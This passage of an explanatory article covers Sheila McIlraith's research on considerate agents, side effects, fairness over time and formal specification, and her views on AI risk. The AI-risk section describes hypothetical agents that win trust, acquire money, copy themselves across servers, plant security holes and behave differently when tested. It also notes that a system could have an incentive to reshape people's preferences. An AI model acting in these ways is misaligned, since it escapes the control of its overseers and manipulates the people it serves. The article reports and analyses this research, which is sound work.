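Separate coefficients for different people let a designer choose whom to favour. In one example, a neighbour loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through her garden. The agent walks around the garden if her coefficient is 1, but if it is 10, the agent also gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route. A negative coefficient would make the agent try to harm that person. In the workshop with α₂ = −1, leaving with the key would be worth −24 + 123 = 99 to the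 first agent, and returning it only 8. The researchers warn about this kind of misuse.

The reward can give the agent a reason never to finish. In most of these examples, the others' expected return is negative because they lose a point at every step. The agent receives its share of that loss only when it stops, so an agent that loses nothing by waiting could wait forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't happen with the expected-return version if the agent loses reward at every step, there is no discounting and finishing is always possible.

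### Side effects in planning

Symbolic planners have mostly avoided this problem because people write their models for one task, often without any way to represent a side effect. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete objectives could become an important issue for future planners. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, proposes three things a planner could try to preserve: the facts that hold at the start, the goals that other agents can reach, and the particular plans those agents would use to reach them.

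In the main example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals can't cross the oil. The direct route cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean only three cells. A better plan lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to take a new route. That plan blocks one of the animals' three goals but spoils two of their three original plans.

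Klassen and colleagues turn the problem into ordinary planning with costs. Once the truck reaches its goal, the planner must go through a list of goals the animals might have. A goal adds no cost if the planner can find a way for the animal to reach it from there, and otherwise it adds a cost. The planner resets the world to the point where the truck stopped before trying the next goal. The lowest-cost complete plan is therefore the one in which the truck blocks the fewest goals. The costs can also reflect how likely or important each goal is.

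They tried this on ten problems, plus two copies padded with irrelevant objects. Across the ten, ordinary plans spoiled 40 of the other agents' 52 listed plans, and the plan-preserving planner spoiled 11. Ordinary plans blocked 6 of 27 listed goals, and the goal-preserving planner blocked 1. Changing as few facts as possible was a poor substitute. In one problem it cut unrequested changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The goal-preserving planner took 14 to 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

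The planner protects only the goals on its list, and it may block other goals to do so. The designer no longer has to foresee every kind of damage but must foresee what people will want. The model must also be able to represent the relevant facts, such as whether a vase is broken. Like the basic version of *Be Considerate*, the method assumes that everyone else waits until the agent has finished.

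### Side effects on what people believe

An agent can also harm people by changing what they know or believe. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) introduced the term "epistemic side effects" for unrequested changes to the knowledge or beliefs of people or other agents. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, its owner will falsely believe it's still there. Changing a person's password means they no longer know how to log in. Even a true belief can be harmful. Suppose Bob stays at home during a pandemic because he thinks the mall is closed. If his virtual assistant tells him it's open, he may go there and get infected.

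The earlier reward misses these effects because V(s′) depends only on the state of the world. In the same kitchen, a person who saw the robot move the plates will act differently from one who didn't. Klassen and colleagues therefore replace V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is everything the person has observed. V depends on both because h determines what the person will do and s′ determines how the world will respond.

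The researchers ran five tests in which a robot cooks a meal and a person then uses the kitchen. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't see what the robot does. They compared the new reward with an ordinary one and with a considerate one that assumes the person can see everything.

In the first three tests, the robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. The ordinary robot puts everything back in the cupboard that is quicker for it. A person looking for the dishes then loses 7 points, and a person who checks only one cupboard never finds them. The robot that assumes full sight puts everything in the other cupboard, so a person looking for utensils loses 1 point. With the new reward, the robot gives up 4 points to return each item to its place, and the person loses nothing.

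In the fourth test, the person can see a warning sign but not the wet floor. Both comparison robots knock the sign over, and the person slips and loses 10 points. The robot that assumes the person sees everything has no reason to protect the sign, since it expects them to see the water. The robot with the new reward gives up 2 points to walk around the sign. In the last test, an open cupboard reveals food that has expired. The person correctly believes there is food there, eats it, gets sick and loses 8 points. Only the robot with the new reward closes the cupboard door.

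The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand, so these tests show only that the reward works when the robot has a good model of the person. The method also gives the robot no reason to avoid giving the person a false belief that doesn't reduce their expected reward. Penalising false beliefs directly would require an explicit model of what people believe, as in epistemic planning. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a language model might eventually supply one.

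### Fairness to a group over time

When an agent's actions affect several people, it also matters when each of them benefits. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen, Elliot Creager and McIlraith, 2023) gives the example of two countries that each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. In one plan, country A gets all its doses in the first two months and country B has to wait. In the other, each country gets 10,000 a month. Both plans end with the same totals, but the first leaves B unprotected for longer. Fairness is therefore non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history of who received what and not only on the current state.

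Their framework records how well each person has done so far, combines these records into a score, and specifies when to check the score. A designer can check it at the end, every month, after every step, or after an event, such as the delivery of another million doses. One common score is Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's totals together. For a fixed number of doses, it is highest when the shares are equal.

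To act fairly, the agent needs a memory of earlier allocations, such as running totals, which serves the same purpose as the state of a reward machine. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a finite memory, like a reward machine, can't track totals that grow forever. This isn't a problem in a run of limited length.

Their algorithm, FairQCM, adapts CRM by using different totals in memory instead of different machine states. In one test, a shop bakes 100 doughnuts, one at a time, for five customers who are each at the counter 80% of the time. FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods, including a neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also outperformed them in a lending simulation with two groups of two applicants, where every method met the bank's profit target. Both simulations are very small.

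Longer runs expose a weakness in exact totals. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, had an agent divide two resources at each step among ten people, two of whom always benefited more than most. An agent with exact totals learned to be fair in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Kumar and Yeoh let old allocations fade instead:

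Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is what a person gains at step t, Zₜ is the remembered total, and γₚ is a number below 1, so the total cannexceed the largest possible gain divided by 1 − γₚ. With γₚ = 0.99, an allocation loses half its weight after about 69 steps. With this setting, the agent learned fair policies at every length tested.

The drawback is that the agent also forgets old injustices, so it would stop compensating someone it had treated badly long ago. Kumar and Yeoh see some forgetting as desirable, because a newcomer shouldn't receive everything until they catch up with someone who was there first. Their comparison leaves out a memory that stores only the gaps between people. Alamdari and colleagues had used one for lending, and it stays small as long as the allocation is roughly even.

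Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, apply the same framework to people who want different things. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. No single dinner will suit them all, but a series of dinners can. They use the term temporal pluralism for a system that reflects different people's values at different times. After every ten dinners, the assistant counts how often each friend has had their preferred food, and its score is the product of these counts.

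The choice of formula can change how the assistant behaves. Because the score is a product, it drops to zero permanently if one friend gets no preferred meal in the first ten dinners, and the assistant then has no reason to make up for the mistake. Klassen and colleagues leave open which formula would suit people best, and suggest looking at how people already take turns and queue. Their position paper, which reports no experiments, also warns that a system may be able to change what people want, and could have an incentive to make their preferences more alike because similar preferences are easier to satisfy.

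## What does McIlraith say about AI risk and how to reduce it?

McIlraith and 24 co-authors warned in a paper that AI could lead to human extinction. In her own talks, she mostly discusses how to tell a machine precisely what people want. The two subjects are related, since the paper lists badly specified objectives among the ways that people could lose control of AI. Her talks are better evidence of her own views, though, because the paper had so many authors.

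### The warning in *Science*

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) published the warning, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, first as a preprint and then in the journal *Science* in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of deep learning, and their co-authors include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The final version came out as political and business leaders gathered for an AI summit in Seoul, according to the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). Tsinghua University, where three of its authors work, published a full Chinese translation. By May 2026 the paper had 232 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature.

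Bengio and colleagues begin their argument with the speed of AI progress. They reported that each year, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these amount to roughly ten times as much effective training computation each year, though they don't claim that ability grows at the same rate. They see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, and they think general systems might outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next, although they say nobody knows how long the missing abilities will take to develop. Only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

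Speed matters more when the systems act by themselves. A person can decide what to do with a chatbot's bad answer, but an autonomous agent with a bad goal acts on it. Somebody could give an agent such a goal on purpose, or a well-meaning developer could do it by accident. The reward might leave out part of what the developer intended, as it did on a small scale with the sleeping dog in the robot's corridor, or the training data might not cover a situation the agent meets later. The agent might then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers or plant security holes in the software it writes to achieve its goal.

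People might also give up control without any scheming by the AI. A company that pays staff to check every AI decision may lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't. Governments and armies face the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues also warn of mass manipulation, surveillance, automated warfare and worsening inequality, and the worst outcome they name is human extinction.

Their research agenda begins with problems that more computing power won't solve. More capable models are better at producing false answers that look convincing, which makes them harder for people to oversee. Models also behave unpredictably in new situations, and researchers don't yet understand the inner workings of large ones. Testing can sometimes reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, such as hacking, but can't rule one out, since a slightly different test or some extra training might bring it out. Any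 rule that relies on a model staying below some level of ability therefore needs a wide safety margin. The agenda also covers bias, the values of the different populations that AI will affect, and defences against AI-assisted attacks.

Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on these problems and on ethical use. They don't show how they calculated the figure, and say only that safety funding should be comparable to funding for new capabilities. They don't say who would check the spending, and a company could get close to a third by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety work.

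McIlraith and her co-authors propose that governments adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on such a policy. Regulators would make companies report incidents, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors deep access to the most powerful models from the start of development. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to require licences, restrict the roles AI can fill, or halt development. Until such laws exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which state what safety measures they'll take if they find specific dangerous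 abilities in a model. Regulators would leave small, predictable models and low-risk academic research largely alone.

The automatic rules depend on measuring a model's abilities, which Bengio and colleagues say nobody can yet do reliably. They therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, who can't go ahead just because tests found no danger. If the science can't yet support an honest safety case for a very capable model, this requirement would in effect ban the model until it can.

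### Present harms and later events

The editors of *Nature* made the best-known objection to warnings of this kind in a June 2023 editorial, before the preprint appeared. They argued that talk of an AI doomsday serves technology companies' interests and hinders regulation of the harms that AI already causes. Bengio and colleagues answer that this is "not a question of either/or", because present and future risks often have similar mechanisms and solutions.

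That answer is convincing for much of what Bengio and colleagues propose. Incident reports, outside audits and legal liability would help people who are refused loans by a biased system, and would also help catch a model that can design a pathogen. The answer is less convincing for money and attention, which are limited. A researcher who spends a year studying whether models fake good behaviour can't spend that year studying hiring software. The proposed third of research budgets is meant to cover both, but Bengio and colleagues don't say how to divide it.

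Some of the technical warnings would be easier to confirm than others. Suppose testers tell a model that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company's computers. This incident would fit the warning about systems that do the wrong thing in situations their developers didn't plan for, but it wouldn't by itself support the more dramatic warning about systems that plot to escape human control.

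Bengio and colleagues also warned that a model might behave differently during tests. Some newer models have produced text during tests expressing suspicion that they are being tested. That suspicion won't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but testers can't simply assume the model will behave the same way in real use.

The demand for enforceable oversight has been partly met. Since August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers companies' internal testing. If they're right, the law falls well short of giving auditors access from the start of development.

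### Ten priorities

A second policy paper, *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), is better evidence of McIlraith's own priorities because she wrote it with only three other people. The four wrote as the founder and leaders of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford-based project with an endowment to keep commissioning studies of AI's effects on society. They thought the field was splitting between people who worry about the short term and those who worry about the long term, and they considered both concerns critically important.

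Catastrophic outcomes come last among their ten priorities, though they don't say the list is ranked. The entry mentions AI-designed pathogens, inescapable dependence on AI, and "irrevocable losses of human control". It calls for laws against deploying powerful systems that don't meet standards of due diligence. A stronger version of this proposal appeared in *Science* a month or so later, adding that governments should be prepared to halt development.

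The *Science* paper covers most of the other priorities briefly or not at all. Horvitz and colleagues want researchers to track AI's effects on jobs and to study slower psychological changes, such as dependence on AI companions. They also want diplomacy that includes authoritarian governments. Two of the ten priorities are about universities, which lack the computing power and data of private labs and are losing staff to them. Three of the four authors are professors, so they have an interest here, but they also argue that academics need access to advanced systems to study problems when they first arise "rather than when it is too late".

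Horvitz and colleagues concede that the list is high-level. It contains no budget shares, thresholds or deadlines, so it is easy to agree with but hard to test. A government with limited money could not use it to decide which of the ten items to drop.

McIlraith and Eric Horvitz had discussed these questions much earlier, in 2008 and 2009, when she sat on a panel about long-term AI futures that he set up as president of AAAI. The panel's interim report recorded overall scepticism about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It didn't give individual members' views, so it's unclear from the report whether McIlraith shared that scepticism. Fifteen years later, she and Horvitz both put their names to the view that people should plan for a possible loss of control.

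### A higher bar than avoiding accidents

At a public panel in Toronto in September 2024, McIlraith said that computer scientists often associate safety with critical systems such as spacecraft and nuclear power plants, but that AI safety is quite different. The University of Toronto's *U of T experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics* reports that she has "a higher bar": AI should promote human flourishing and let people live with dignity and purpose, as valued contributors to society.

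A nuclear plant is safe if it doesn't harm anyone, whereas an AI system could avoid every accident and still leave millions of people with nothing useful to do. But it is much harder to tell whether anybody has met the higher standard. Engineers can measure a radiation leak, but McIlraith didn't propose a way to measure dignity. Roger Grosse, a Toronto computer scientist on the same panel, raised a related problem. He said that developers of models with potentially catastrophic abilities can't just ask for trust, and that showing these models are properly safeguarded will take new research.

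Her current research project, which Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes as "Purposeful Theory of Mind", aims to meet part of this standard. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. McIlraith wants AI to use that ability to consider how its actions affect people's welfare and their power to act, and to have an incentive to choose accordingly. The project continues her work on considerate agents, which still lacks a realistic way to find out what people value.

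McIlraith has presented this work at several meetings of alignment researchers. Her CV lists short talks on epistemic side effects in New Orleans in December 2023 and on formal languages in California in October 2024. It lists no talk at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held in Paris in February 2025. *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account of that conference by Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where she is an associate director, covers contributions by Hinton, Hadfield and the researcher Evi Micha but doesn't mention one by her.

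### The case for formal languages

McIlraith made her most specific proposal in the California talk, *Using Formal Languages* (2024). She argued that formal languages are still needed where precision matters, as in safety-critical systems, though she accepted that people will mostly talk to computers in ordinary language now that large language models make this possible. She counted mathematics, programming languages, musical notation and logic as formal languages.

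A formal language has exact rules for what each expression means, so a computer can interpret it without ambiguity. The meaning of a long expression follows from the meanings of its parts. There is also usually a method of sound reasoning, which never leads from true statements to a false one. Two of her household examples show what this adds:

□(○enters_bath → water_38_to_43)

□(someone_asleep → ¬vacuum)

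The circle ○ means "at the next step", so the first formula requires the water to be between 38 and 43 degrees Celsius whenever somebody is about to enter the bath. The second forbids the robot to vacuum while anyone is asleep. Suppose the owner adds ◇vacuum, which means "vacuum at some point". A program can prove that the robot can obey the last two rules only if there is a moment when everybody is awake. If a night nurse sleeps all day and the family sleeps all night, the program can report the conflict before the robot starts work. A language model might also detect the conflict, but it isn't guaranteed to.

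Another of her examples is a robot that helps a person from a car to the sidewalk. It has to open the door, help the person stand, move them clear, close the door and walk them across. She said an agent that has done half of this shouldn't get half the reward, because it may have left somebody in the middle of the road. A reward machine can avoid partial credit by giving the reward only on the last step. But then an agent that abandons the person halfway gets nothing, the same as an agent that never opened the door, so the designer also needs to penalize stopping partway.

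Her instruction to serve whoever has waited longest is harder to write down because basic LTL can't compare waiting times. A labelling function would have to identify who is next, and it could be wrong.

A deeper objection is that many human values cannot be stated formally at all. Hadfield, who co-wrote the *Science* paper with McIlraith, has developed a version of this objection. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* gives the example of a red light. The written rule is to stop, but somebody who sees many cars drive through it on an empty street at night may conclude that people there accept this. That unwritten norm came from the behaviour of many people, and it can change. Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that static documents such as constitutions are therefore not enough, and that AI systems should be able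 to follow a society's norms as they change.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to McIlraith's case, because she never proposed to write all human values in logic. She also lists as useful tools default reasoning, for rules that hold unless there is an exception, and deontic logic, for obligation and permission. Somebody still has to notice each exception, so these tools won't keep up with every custom. Formal rules work best where exceptions would be unwelcome. For example, a care robot shouldn't learn from the neighbours' habits that a 50-degree bath is acceptable. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith reported at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that checking rules in logic found breaches that language-model judges missed.

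The objection is stronger against her higher bar. Bath temperatures and sleeping hours are easy to formalise, but Hadfield has in mind values like dignity and purpose. Formal languages can be used to protect some of the conditions for a good life, but not to define what a good life is.

McIlraith's two keynotes in 2026 approached AI risk differently. The abstract for a talk in May, in CAIAC's *Speakers*, describes language as a "signal-symbol nexus". Signals are the numerical data that learning systems work with, such as camera images, and symbols are discrete terms such as "coffee" or "office". McIlraith argued that language, both natural and formal, connects the two. People can use it to state norms and safety constraints, and a learning agent can use its structure to learn faster. Her group's experiments with reward machines, mostly in simulation, support the claim about speed.

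In July she spoke to software engineers in Montreal. The abstract of her talk, *Towards Building Safer AI Systems* (McIlraith, 2026), describes a tension between adopting AI carefully and seizing its economic benefits quickly, at a time when many Western countries report low public trust. She proposed drawing on decades of experience with formal methods and safety-critical systems, from generating programs automatically to verifying, testing, auditing and monitoring them. This proposal is compatible with her 2024 remark that AI safety is quite different from the safety of critical systems if the old methods can check particular rules and the higher bar describes what those rules are for. Neither abstract mentions extinction or a share of research budgets.

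### Institutions and teaching

McIlraith also holds positions that let her act on these views. She became research lead of the Schwartz Reisman Institute in 2020 and an associate director in 2021. The institute brings computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, the mix of disciplines that *Now, Later, and Lasting* calls for. She joined the AI100 standing committee in 2018 and has chaired it since 2025. AI100 published major studies in 2016 and 2021. It has no power over companies, so its influence comes from the questions it asks and the experts it recruits.

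She has also sat on the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute since 2025. The *Science* paper recommended national institutions with technical expertise and the authority to act quickly. The Canadian institute can provide expertise, but the government founded it in 2024 to do research, not to license models or order companies to stop.

Her most direct influence may be on students. In 2020 McIlraith and colleagues in computer science and philosophy launched Toronto's Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, the first programme of its kind in Canada, according to Vollick (2023), in *Sheila McIlraith, Vector Institute*. Students discuss ethical questions within their ordinary computer science courses. Two of the published modules use pandemic contact tracing and exposure notification, one to teach ethical trade-offs and the other to teach how to justify a decision. The aim is to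 give future developers the knowledge, skills and incentives to consider ethics when they design technology.

The University of Toronto said in 2023 that it expected about 7,000 students to take part the following year, and it puts annual enrolment at close to 10,000 by 2026. These figures don't show whether graduates build anything differently. Diane Horton, McIlraith and their colleagues have studied the programme's effects in three papers. They asked in 2022 whether the modules work, in 2023 whether having more of them is better, and in 2024 whether they have any impact beyond the classroom.
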